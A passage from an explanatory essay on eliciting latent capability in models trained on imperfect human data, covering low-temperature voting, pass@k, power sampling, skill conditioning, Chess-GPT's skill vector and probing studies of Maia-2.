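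Percentages also become misleading near 100%. One solution is to treat each problem as an opponent and use the Elo formula, which has the same shape as the simplest model in item response theory. If all the problems are equally hard, a model that scores 70% is 147 points above them and a model that scores 98% is 676 points above them, a gap of 529 points. Going from 98% to 99% would add another 122 points, although it takes only one more right answer in a hundred.

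Choosing the best of several methods biases the measured score upward. Suppose the evaluator tries 20 prompts on 100 problems, and none of the prompts has any effect. If the true score is 70%, chance typically moves each result by about 4.6 points. The best of 20 independent results will then average about 79%, which would look like a gap of 9 points. She can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of problems and measuring both scores on another.

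The following table shows how she might interpret the results for three hypothetical models, using 100 new problems on which the pupils average 70%.

| Mean sample score | Best elicited score | Gap | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 72% | 3 points | Chance could explain the gap, so she has found no hidden capability |
| 70% | 98% | 28 points | The model has a capability hidden behind human-level samples, but a careful pupil has it too |
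| 41% | 70% | 29 points | The model has a latent capability, but its samples were never human-level |

The third model might be losing track of the format or producing mistakes that no pupil would make. Elicitation has brought it up to the pupils' level, but this doesn't support the idea that imitating people hid an ability.

The first model shows that the claim can fail, as long as the evaluator decides beforehand which methods to try and how large a gap would count. Without a fixed list of methods, she could always respond to a small gap by trying another prompt.

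## First test: change only how outputs are drawn

The easiest way to look for hidden capability is to keep the model and prompt fixed and change only how a program picks outputs from the model's probabilities. The program can draw at a lower temperature, or draw many outputs and take the most common answer. Neither method gives the model new information, so any improvement must come from probabilities it already had.

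### Low temperature as a vote among authors

To sample at temperature T, a program raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

new probability = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all possible outputs)

At T = 1, nothing changes. At T = 0.5, the program squares each probability, so an output that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely output approaches 1.

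Suppose that in a chess position, 45% of players make the good move, 30% make one blunder and 25% make another, and that a model predicts exactly these shares. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The squares are 0.2025, 0.09 and 0.0625, which sum to 0.355, so the good move's probability rises to 57%. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always plays the good move, even though most of the players blundered. In a second position, 40% of players find the good move and 60% make the same blunder, so lowering the temperature makes the model blunder more often.

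| Probability of the right answer | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 | T near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess position with two different blunders | 45% | 57% | 77% | 100% |
| Chess position with one shared blunder | 40% | 31% | 16% | 0% |
| 52 − 38, answered by a pupil the model knows nothing about | 70% | 92% | 99% | 100% |

In effect, the players vote on the move, and the most popular choice wins, even without a majority. Lowering the temperature removes errors that differ from person to person but reinforces those that most people share.

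The last row uses the class from the subtraction example, where 20% of pupils answer 26 because of a common bug and 10% make slips. At a temperature of 0.5, slips fall from 10% of answers to 0.1%, while the bug only falls from 20% to 7.5%. But lowering the temperature favors whichever answer the model already gives the highest probability, and that depends on which pupils might be writing. If the pupil's earlier answers reveal the bug, the model gives 26 a probability of 90%, and a temperature of 0.5 raises this to more than 99.9%. So a model that is good at recognizing who makes which mistake gains less from this test than a model that can't tell the authors apart.

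### ChessFormer

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tried this with real players' games. They started with about a billion Lichess games from 2023 and trained networks of 50 million parameters, called ChessFormer, on the games of players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. A ChessFormer takes a game as input in the form of a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicts the next character. It isn't given the board, the rules or the players' ratings, and it can write illegal moves. If it doesn't produce a legal move in five tries, it loses the game.

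Zhang and colleagues rated each network by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, whose ratings they had measured in games against the Maia bots. They repeated this at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. At 0.001, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though another passage in the paper puts the first at about 1450. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1500 has an expected score of 0.95 against someone rated 1000 and 0.76 against someone rated 1300. At temperature 1, neither network surpassed the players it had learned from, and the network with a cap of 1500 didn't do so at any temperature.

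The failure at temperature 1 is what their theory predicts. Suppose that k authors are equally likely to have responded to any given prompt, and that the model has learned the exact average of their probabilities. The average score of its unaltered samples is then the average of the authors' scores:

R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

An average can't be higher than its largest term, so the samples can't beat the best author. If three players find the best move 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, the model finds it 50% of the time. This holds even with unlimited data and a perfect network.

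The theory allows very large gains at low temperatures. A player who picks the best move 10% of the time and otherwise picks at random from 30 legal moves will play the best move 13% of the time and each of the others 3% of the time. A model that has learned these frequencies plays perfectly at a temperature near zero, even though it learned only from a very weak player. Real players' mistakes are less random than this, which is presumably why ChessFormer stopped so far short of perfect play.

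Zhang and colleagues also looked at where the improvement came from. They took the positions from 100 games played by the network with a cap of 1000, drew 100 moves in each position at temperature 1, and compared these with the move the network had played at 0.001. By Stockfish's estimate, the lower temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. The gain was small in most positions but more than 5 points in some. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This is consistent with weak players playing reasonably until they make one serious blunder at a critical moment. If different players blunder in different ways, the vote removes the blunder and changes little else in the game.

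They attribute the third network's failure to a lack of variety in its data. They calculated the entropy of the moves people chose in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. It was highest when players' ratings were capped at 1000, lower with the cap at 1300 and lowest at 1500. On this view, stronger players' remaining mistakes have more in common, so a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a noisy player rated 2000 in the way that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy player rated 1500.

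The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from only three data sets, and because most middlegame positions occur only once, the measurement covers mainly openings and endgames. Both successful networks stopped at about the same rating, which we would also expect if a network of this size, playing without a board, couldn't get much beyond 1500 no matter whom it learned from.

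A rating of 1500 is also about average for a Lichess player. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating their result as a sign of superhuman AI. They say removing noise from human play is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. The same voting effect helps the Maia bot outplay the people whose moves it predicts.

### Three ways to do better than every author

Voting is only one way a model can surpass the people it learned from. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three, and test each with simulated authors who write about a fictional world. They kept the structure of a large database of facts but replaced the people, countries and so on with invented ones, so no model could have seen the facts before. Each simulated author believes some true claims and some false ones, and writes short paragraphs about them.

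**Skill denoising** is the voting described above. Every author knew the same share of the facts and made errors independently of the others. When 100 authors each knew only 20% of the facts, a GPT-2 model trained further on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0 and close to 20% at temperature 1. A true answer can win with a fifth of the votes because the rest are scattered over many false answers.

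**Skill selection** relies on people writing mostly about what they know. Suppose lawyers are right about law 90% of the time and about medicine 30% of the time, and the reverse is true of doctors. Each is right 60% of the time on an even mix of questions. If lawyers write 80% of the text about law and doctors write 80% of the text about medicine, a perfect predictor's unaltered samples are right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time. The samples beat every author without any change of temperature because each question gives more weight to the authors who know the subject, whereas the proof in *Transcendence* assumes equal weights.

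In the experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and varied how strongly authors kept to their own areas. The model's accuracy rose as authors kept more closely to what they knew, and with enough authors it was nearly perfect even when each knew only 1% of the facts. Selection can also overcome shared misconceptions, which make a simple vote wrong, as long as the people who hold them write less about the subject than experts do.

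**Skill generalization** means answering a question that no author could. For example, one author might know who founded a company and another might know where that person was born, but no author knows both. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter language model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that individual authors did know. It then answered 34% of the two-step questions that no author could answer, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which words tend to occur together. More varied wording raised the model's accuracy to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised accuracy to more than 60%, because the model then only had to recall two facts that different authors knew.

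Of the three, only generalization produces answers no author had, and it has little to do with changing the temperature. None of the three requires the model to work out the right answer in order to predict a wrong one. Selection raises the quality of ordinary samples, so the ability it produces isn't hidden. The experiments are also artificial, because the simulated authors' errors are random substitutions of one name for another. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover discovering skills that none of the sources has.

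### Counting a success in any of many attempts

With language models, researchers often draw many answers to each problem and count the problem as solved if at least one is right. They call this score pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 2% of the time per attempt has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Researchers estimate pass@k from N samples by calculating the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain at least one right answer. If one of ten samples is right, half of all sets of five contain it, so the estimated pass@5 is 50%.

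In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from models that are now old. A model with two billion parameters solved 0.02% of programming contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On a set of 128 competition mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% with 100 attempts and 98.4% with 10,000.

But someone still has to identify the right answer among the samples. When Brown and colleagues selected an answer by majority vote or by scores from another model, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The other 57 points are problems where the samples included a right answer but neither method selected it. In programming, automatic tests can identify right answers, but the tests may supply knowledge the model lacks.

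A high pass@k can also result from guessing. A program that writes a random two-digit number has a 67% chance of solving 52 − 38 within 100 attempts. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten blind guesses have a 94% chance of including the right one. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, Pythia-160M, a model with only 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of the mathematics problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. The 57% doesn't show that the model is good at competition mathematics, because the scoring checked only the final answer, which is often a small number. On the programming contest problems, where an answer is a whole program that has to pass tests, all eight Pythia models scored zero even with 10,000 attempts. This could be because such programs are harder to guess, or because Pythia was trained on too little code, as Brown and colleagues suspect.

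*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) states the objection mathematically. It shows that as k grows, the pass@k score approaches the share of problems the model has any chance of solving, however small. The paper suggests instead reporting the share of problems a model solves with at least a given reliability, such as 50%. This is closer to what an evaluator needs, because she could not get the model to provide a right answer that turns up once in 10,000 attempts and that only an answer key can identify.

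### Sharpening whole answers instead of single tokens

A program that lowers the temperature does so one token at a time, and picking the most likely token at each step doesn't always produce the most likely answer. Suppose a chess model treats each move as a string of characters, as ChessFormer does, and gives 40% to Bb5 (a bishop move), 35% to Nf3 and 25% to Nc3 (both knight moves). The first character is N 60% of the time. At temperature 0.25, the program picks N 84% of the time, so Bb5 falls from 40% to 16%. If the program instead raises the probabilities of the whole moves to the fourth power and rescales them, Bb5 rises to 58%.

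Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, apply this second method to whole solutions. They call it power sampling. Exact calculation is impossible because there are far too many possible texts, so they approximate it by rewriting:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random point in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares how probable the model finds the two versions. It usually keeps the more probable one and occasionally the other.
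4. After ten rewrites, the model adds the next block.

The method needs no answer key and no further training, but it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Karan and Du compared it with training by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The table gives their results for two base models on mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level multiple-choice science questions (GPQA).

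| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
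| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |

These gains are large for a change made without teaching the model anything new, and they count as latent capability under the definition OpenAI's researchers gave for Codex. Most of the improvement in mathematics comes from lowering the temperature, without the more elaborate method. This accounts for 19 of the 25 points the first model gained and 13 of the 21 the second gained.

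The results don't show that the capability was hidden behind human-level samples, because Karan and Du didn't measure how well human authors do on these problems. Published solutions to competition problems are mostly right, so a model that gets half of them wrong is probably less accurate than the text it imitates. It would then resemble the third hypothetical model in the previous section, whose samples were never human-level. One odd token can ruin a long solution, and a low temperature makes odd tokens rare. Much of the gain may come from removing mistakes that the model introduced and no person made.

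Later work has confirmed that sharpening helps but cast doubt on the explanation. *Power-SMC* (2026) introduced a sampler that runs 7 to 40 times faster than the original and does at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that neither sampler reaches its target distribution. Both mostly keep the most probable candidates and discard the rest.

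A much simpler procedure does almost as well. On MATH500, Talwar and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 39.0% to 63.1% just by lowering the temperature, and to 67.2% by drawing several low-temperature answers and keeping the one with the highest average log-probability per token, compared with 70.6% for *Power-SMC*. When they trained the model to match the intended distribution more faithfully, it ended up giving very short answers, because a short text has fewer tokens to lower its probability. The most probable text can therefore be quite different from the best text.

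The gains also shrink on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-4B-Base on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The model scored 10.0% with ordinary sampling and 9.6% with power sampling on the 2024 problems, and 9.6% and 13.8% on the 2025 problems. Always taking the most likely token gave 16.7% in 2024 and 13.3% in 2025, so power sampling brought no consistent benefit. The ordinary sampling was already sharpened by a temperature of 0.6, which left less for power sampling to add.

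On MATH500, power sampling did raise this model's average score by about two points. But given eight attempts per problem, the model solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once with power sampling, compared with 408 with ordinary sampling. Sharpening mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Yet forcing the same model to begin with the word "Alright", as a version trained by reinforcement learning always did, raised its score on four years of AIME problems from 10.0% to 13.2%. So if sharpening doesn't improve a model's score, that is only weak evidence that the model has no hidden capability.

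Shared errors cause the same problem in language as in chess. Suppose that three different correct solutions each have a probability of 15%, one wrong solution has 30%, and the rest is scattered across other solutions. If the program draws many solutions and picks the most common final answer, it picks the right one, which appears in about 45% of the draws. If it first raises each solution's probability to the fourth power, the wrong solution becomes about five times as likely as the three correct ones together.

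Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found this effect in real models in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*. Power sampling lowered the accuracy of such votes in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 percentage points. In a typical case, the total probability of correct solutions rose, but the probability of the most likely wrong answer rose more.

*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that sharpening changes a model's probabilities mainly at a few points where it is very uncertain about the next token, much as a chess game depends on a few moments. Voting then works only if the right choice already has enough probability at those points. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) found that sampling and voting account for much of the gain that a more elaborate method achieves on strong models. Weaker models can produce many different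 answers without giving the right one enough probability to win the vote.

### What a pass or a failure says about accounts A, B and C

The model passes this test if right answers become clearly more common when we change only how outputs are drawn. Account C, in which the model has learned only how often errors occur, can explain a pass on its own, as it can for the Maia bot. In a long solution, the right step only has to be the most common one at most points. A pass therefore shows that the model can do better than its samples, but it gives no special support to account A, in which the model computes the right answer while predicting the wrong one.

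A failure is compatible with all three accounts. For example, a pupil who adds the numerators and adds the denominators will answer 3/7 + 2/9 with 5/16 instead of 41/63. If the model gives 5/16 the highest probability, for whatever reason, lowering the temperature only makes that answer more likely. A failure can also mean that the model can't add fractions.

An evaluator can learn more from this test by looking at the small probabilities instead of the most likely answer. Suppose that, after several of the pupil's wrong answers, the model still gives the correct answer, 41/63, a probability of 2%. That is about 200 times the chance of guessing it at random from the 9,801 ways to write a fraction with both numbers between 1 and 99. She can compare it with the probability of a similar but wrong fraction, such as 43/63. If 41/63 is far more likely, and the model can't have memorized the sum,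 then it computed 41/63 while predicting the pupil's mistake.

Drawing 100 samples and counting a success in any of them would find the same 2%, but without the comparison it couldn't rule out luck. The language experiments above can't provide this evidence because they prompt for correct solutions and never show an author making mistakes. Even a clear result would leave part of account A open, because a model that emulates several methods at once, one of which happens to be correct, would give 41/63 the same 2% without treating it as the right answer.

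## Second test: change what the model is told about the author

Changing how outputs are sampled can't remove an error to which the model assigns high probability, but an evaluator can also change the evidence about the author. She can tell the model that the author is an expert, remove the author's earlier mistakes from the prompt, or raise the player rating given to a chess model. These are all forms of skill conditioning, which means giving a predictor evidence of the author's skill so that it predicts accordingly.

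### How a few mistakes change the prediction

Suppose a model has learned from equal numbers of novices and experts. Novices get 60% of questions wrong and experts get 20% wrong, so an error is three times as likely from a novice. If we treat each author's answers as independent, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the author is a novice:

odds after an answer = odds before × (probability of that result from a novice / probability from an expert)

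The odds that the author is a novice rather than an expert start at 1 to 1. The first error raises them to 3 to 1 and the second to 9 to 1, so the probability that the author is an expert falls from 50% to 25% and then to 10%. Experts answer correctly 80% of the time and novices 40%, so each right answer halves the odds.

| What the prompt shows | Probability that the author is an expert | Probability that the next answer is wrong |
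|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 40% |
| One error | 25% | 50% |
| Two errors | 10% | 56% |
| Two errors, then three right answers | 47% | 41% |
| Two errors, and a label 20 times as common on experts' work | 69% | 32% |

After two errors, the best prediction is that the next answer has a 56% chance of being wrong, even for a model that could answer every question correctly. A capable model can therefore perform badly because its prompt suggests a weak author.

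The label in the last row helps only because it reliably accompanied good work in the training data. Much of the text in which people call themselves experts may come from non-experts, so the claim should have little effect on a model that has learned this. Even a label that only experts carried would lower the error rate only to 20%, the experts' own rate, because in this calculation skill conditioning can pick out the best authors but can't surpass them.

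The same inference applies to text the model has written itself. A slip in the first line of a solution is evidence of a weak author, so it makes further errors more likely.

### Recognizing the individual

To predict idiosyncratic errors, a model must infer more than the author's general level. Chess players are easy to tell apart. The personal models described earlier could pick one player out of 400 from 100 games, and Monroe and colleagues cite later work that reliably identifies players from a few. In their own tests, giving Maia-3 the earlier positions in a game improved its predictions most for weak players and steadily less as ratings rose. They suggest that weak play is inconsistent, so the model gains more from learning about the particular player.

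Language models can also infer much about who wrote a text. Staab, Vero and colleagues (*Beyond Memorization*, 2023) asked models to guess personal details such as location and income from people's Reddit comments, and the best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026) used language models to link pseudonymous accounts to the people behind them.

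These results show what models can infer about an author when asked, but not that a base model makes the same inferences while predicting the next token, or that knowing someone's city helps to predict her arithmetic mistakes. The tests on real pupils come closer to that question, and in those tests the models did no better with 400 earlier answers than with 50.

### Chess-GPT and its skill vector

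Chess-GPT is the clearest evidence that a predictor can play badly because of its estimate of who the author is. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two networks of 25 million and 50 million parameters on 16 million Lichess games. Like ChessFormer, the networks learned only to predict the next character of a written game.

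Karvonen trained a simple classifier on the networks' internal states to find out whether they had learned to estimate skill. The classifier predicted whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050, based on a point between turns 25 and 35. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network. The same kind of classifier scored 69.3% on an untrained network with random parameters, so some of the information is easy to extract from the moves themselves, and the other 21 points come from something the larger network learned.

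He then had the networks play against the weakest level of Stockfish, which he puts at a rating of about 1300. The larger network scored 69.6% in games that began normally and 16.7% in games that began with 20 random moves.

This could mean that the network can play well only from familiar positions, but Karvonen had another explanation. A game that opens with 20 random moves doesn't look like the work of strong players, so a model that predicts moves well should predict weak ones from there. To test this, he averaged the network's internal states over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 games by weak ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. While the network played, he added this "skill vector" to its internal states to make it play better, or subtracted it to make it play worse. The table gives the scores over 5,000 games, counting a draw as half a win.

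| Network and opening | Unaltered | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal opening | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 25 million parameters, normal opening | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 50 million parameters, random opening | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters, random opening | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

By the Elo formula, adding the vector raised the larger network's rating by about 230 points after a random opening, but by only about 20 after a normal one. Karvonen reports the best settings he found, which biases the scores upward. Each score comes from 5,000 games, so chance moves it by only about 0.7 percentage points. This bias therefore can't explain the gain of 26 percentage points after random openings, but it could explain part of the 2.7-point gain after normal ones.

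The classifier also labeled 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. This is weak evidence on its own, because the classifier must choose one of two labels even for a game unlike any it has seen. The vector provides stronger evidence. Karvonen made it from ordinary games, so it contains no information about how to play strange positions, yet it restored about half of what the larger network had lost. In his blog post about the experiments, *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model*, he leaves open why it didn't restore the rest. The network may generalize poorly to such positions, or the vector may be too crude to bring out everything the network can do.

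The result counts against account C, in which the model has learned only how often errors occur. Positions that follow 20 random moves are almost certainly new to the network, so it needed some general ability to play better in order to improve in them. The result fits both other accounts. The network may have been finding good moves and predicting worse ones (account A), or emulating weak players until the vector switched it to emulating stronger ones (account B).

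It also does not reveal any ability beyond that of the people in the data. Even with the vector, the larger network's score after normal openings corresponds to a rating of about 1470, below the average of 1690 in its training games. The random openings hid an ability that the network already shows in ordinary games.

### Naming an expert in the prompt

Karvonen compares the random openings to the nonsense questions that critics put to GPT-3. When one critic asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, GPT-3 answered two. The critics concluded that it understood nothing, but GPT-3 was a base model, and in ordinary text a question in this format usually gets an answer in the same style. GPT-3 could easily express doubt when the prompt told it to reply "yo be real" to nonsense.

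Naming an expert is a more direct way to change the supposed author. An older forum post, *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, describes using a prompt that calls ChatGPT a chess grandmaster to get it to play about as well as a decent club player would blindfolded. The prompt also included an instruction to win as quickly as possible and repeated the moves so far before each of ChatGPT's turns, so we can't tell how much the grandmaster label contributed.

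In a more controlled comparison, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues found that models answered questions better when told to play an expert in the relevant subject than an expert in a different one (*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, 2023).

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that effects like this occur because a model groups authors who tend to be truthful into a "truthful persona". If authors who are reliable about medicine also tend to be reliable about history, then evidence about one subject should change the model's predictions about the other, as in the calculation with Bayes' rule. In experiments with artificial authors, truthfulness carried over to new cases only when the truthful authors in the training data had enough in common for the model to group them.

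Expert prompts seem to help newer models much less. In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) gave six models difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects such as science and law. Telling a model it was an expert in the subject made no significant difference for five of the six. Telling it to answer as a layperson or a young child generally lowered its score.

Chess-GPT shows the same asymmetry after normal openings, where the larger network gained 2.7 points when the skill vector was added and lost 57.7 when it was subtracted. If a model already performs close to its best, describing the author as more skilled can help it only a little, but describing the author as less skilled can make it much worse. Chatbots are probably already close to their best, because instruction tuning and reinforcement learning reward good answers whatever the prompt implies about the author.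 If an expert prompt doesn't help a chatbot, that is weak evidence about its base model, whose performance still depends on the supposed author.

An evaluator who runs this test on a base model should therefore change more than the author's title. Correct earlier answers, or the layout of a published answer key, may be stronger evidence of the author's skill than the word "expert". She should also try a label of the same length that is unrelated to skill, since any change to a prompt can change the score.

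### Asking for more skill than any author had

In the calculation with novices and experts, no label could bring the error rate below the experts' 20%. A real network might not have this limit. If it has learned how moves change as ratings rise from 1000 to 2000 and from 2000 to 3000, it might continue the pattern to 4000, a rating no human has reached.

Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied a similar request. *Decision Transformer* (2021) describes a network that learns from records of past behavior, each marked with the return, or total reward, that followed. The user names a target return, and the network predicts what an agent that went on to earn it would do next. After each action, the user lowers the target by the reward received and repeats the process.

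Asking a model for a good outcome can produce much better behavior than the average record it was trained on. In one task, an agent has to pick up a key in the first room to earn a reward at a door two rooms later. Agents that moved at random succeeded 3.1% of the time. A network trained on 10,000 of their attempts succeeded 94.6% of the time when the user asked for a success. A network that imitated only the successful attempts did just as well, at 95.1%, so asking for a success had selected good behavior that was already in the records.

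*Decision Transformer* also reports that on some Atari games, such as Seaquest, users could ask for a higher score than any in the records, and takes this as a sign that the network can sometimes extrapolate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this is unreliable because training adjusts the network's behavior only for returns that occur in the data. Training therefore doesn't determine what the network will do when someone asks for far more.

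*Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) gives a deterministic example in which the request fails. The best possible return over two steps is 2, but the records from the same starting point all have a return of 1, split equally between two first actions. The network has therefore never seen a target of 2 from that point. If it treats a request for 2 like a request for 1, the closest one it knows, it picks the first action at random and doesn't combine parts of different records into a better route. The proof assumes that the network falls back on familiar requests, and a network that generalized differently might do better.

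*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) examines a separate problem, caused by luck. Suppose one action always earns 5, while another earns 10 a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise. Every record with a return of 10 comes from the gamble, so a network asked for 10 will always gamble and earn 1 on average. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces such failures to a mismatch between the success the user asks for and the result she wants. It shows that when the two match, imitating successes is a cautious way to improve, though it changes behavior too little when actions have little effect on the outcome.

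A predictor asked for a chess game that White wins may predict a weak Black instead of a brilliant White, because White can win by luck when Black blunders. This weakens the suggestion, made in the debate about Yudkowsky's post, that a predictor might play superhuman chess if given that request. Asking for a rating is better because a rating summarizes many games, so most of the luck averages out.

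Not every chess model can take a request for superhuman skill. Maia-2 can't, because Tang and colleagues put all players rated above 2000 into one category. Maia-3 can, because its rating input is a blend of two learned vectors, one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5000:

input for rating k = (1 − k/5000) × weak vector + (k/5000) × strong vector

Human ratings run from about 500 to 3000, so in training the strong vector never makes up much more than 60% of the blend. Setting the rating to 4000 raises that share to 80%. CSSLab's released program, *Maia-3*, lets users set both players' ratings, and its instructions give no maximum. But Monroe and colleagues report no results above the human range, and nobody else appears to have published any.

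Such a test may show little. Karvonen found that when he added too much of the skill vector, Chess-GPT wrote illegal moves and random characters. A model can also fall short of a requested rating that humans reach. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* reports that Allie, told to play at its opponent's rating, needed search to compete with players rated 2500, and was much further from their level without it. This is probably because strong players calculate many moves ahead, which is hard for a network to match in a single step. Data on the strongest players are also scarce, with only 205 positions in the standard test set rated above 2850.

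The evaluator would keep the temperature fixed, so that voting among players couldn't affect the comparison, and have Maia-3 play several hundred games at settings such as 2500, 3000, 3500 and 4000 against engines of known strength. If its results kept improving above 3000, the network would have learned something about good play that goes beyond what each group of players does. That wouldn't make it superhuman, because a network that plays like a 2300 when set to 3000 could gain 200 points at 4000 and still be weaker than many people it learned from. The evaluator would therefore have to compare its measured strength with that of the best human players. If its play got worse above 3000, she would learn much less, because nothing in training determined how the network should respond to those settings.

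## Third test: read the model's internal states

Someone with access to a model's internal states can check whether they contain the right answer while the model predicts a wrong one. These states are the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next as the network processes an input.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one fact from the internal states. To find out whether a chess network registers an attack on a knight, they collect its states for positions with such an attack and positions without one. The probe learns a weight for each number in the state and computes

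score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

where the z's are the numbers in the state, and the w's and b are what the probe learned. It answers "attacked" if the score is above zero. If its answers are right for new positions too, the states contain the information. Karvonen's classifier for Chess-GPT's estimate of player skill was a probe.

A probe can find only what researchers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each state as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers then check which features match something they recognize, such as an attack on the queen.

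Neither method shows whether the network uses the information. Researchers test this by steering, which means changing the states while the network runs, for example by amplifying one feature, and checking whether the output changes. Adding the skill vector to Chess-GPT was a form of steering.

### The same position at eleven ratings

*Playing Dumb* applies all three methods to Maia-2. The researchers showed the network each position at eleven rating settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and always gave both players the same rating. They kept the 2.28 million positions where Maia-2's top move changes once as the rating rises, from a worse move to the best one. In 1.15 million of these, the top move at the lowest setting was a blunder by the 10-point standard used earlier.

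They considered two explanations for the blunders. At low settings, the network might no longer represent the facts that point to the right move. Or it might still represent them but give them less influence over its choice.

To test the first explanation, they listed 172 facts that a program can read from the board. Most concern single squares, such as whether the piece on e5 has more attackers than defenders. Others concern king safety or forks, in which one piece attacks two more valuable pieces at once. In 93.6% of the positions, at least one of these facts required a response that Maia-2 made at high settings and missed at low ones.

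The probes for these facts were right about 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy barely depended on the rating, typically varying by 0.57 percentage points across the eleven settings. Probes trained on states from the highest setting were still right about 93% of the time on states from the lowest.

The researchers then retrained the network's output layer separately for each of the 71 facts that had enough positions, leaving everything before it unchanged. This layer turns the final state into a score for each move. It holds 8.2% of the parameters and doesn't receive the rating. The researchers also steered the network by amplifying the features that best matched each fact, with random features amplified as a control.

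| Change to Maia-2 | Best move found, ratings below 1200 | Best move found, ratings 1800–1999 | Blunders at settings too low for the unaltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 89.4% | 52.5% |
| Random features amplified | 16.3% | 89.4% | 47.3% |
| Matching features amplified | 42.7% | 90.7% | 32.1% |
| Output layer retrained | 82.8% | 91.2% | 8.0% |

An output layer trained only on states from the highest setting found the best move 80.0% of the time at ratings below 1200. Its training data included no low-rating states, so most of the gain can't come from fitting those states. After steering, the probes' average accuracy changed by less than one point. *Playing Dumb* therefore favors the second explanation, in which the rating changes how Maia-2 uses what it represents.

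### What the retrained output layers show

The researchers selected positions that Maia-2 solves at high ratings, so they already knew that changing the rating input was enough to bring out a latent capability. The experiment adds evidence about what the internal states contain when the network plays badly. The selection also exaggerates the gap. The unaltered model's accuracy at the lowest setting is zero by construction, so the 14.4% for that band comes entirely from the 1100s setting. We also can't infer anything from the result about positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at every rating.

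The 82.8% probably overstates how much information about the right move the low-rating states contain. For each fact, the researchers trained and tested the output layer only on positions where the best move responds to that fact. If the fact is that an enemy piece on e5 has too few defenders, the best move in every position deals with that piece, for example by capturing it. An output layer could improve a lot just by raising the score of every capture on e5.

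This would also explain why the retrained layers do badly on positions chosen for other facts, where their average score is below the unaltered model's in every band except the lowest. *Playing Dumb* takes this as evidence that the layers didn't just learn to play better chess in general. That conclusion is reasonable, but the layers could still have learned the shortcut. Steering has a similar weakness, because the researchers used the relevant fact to choose which features to amplify. A fairer test would train one output layer on all the positions together.

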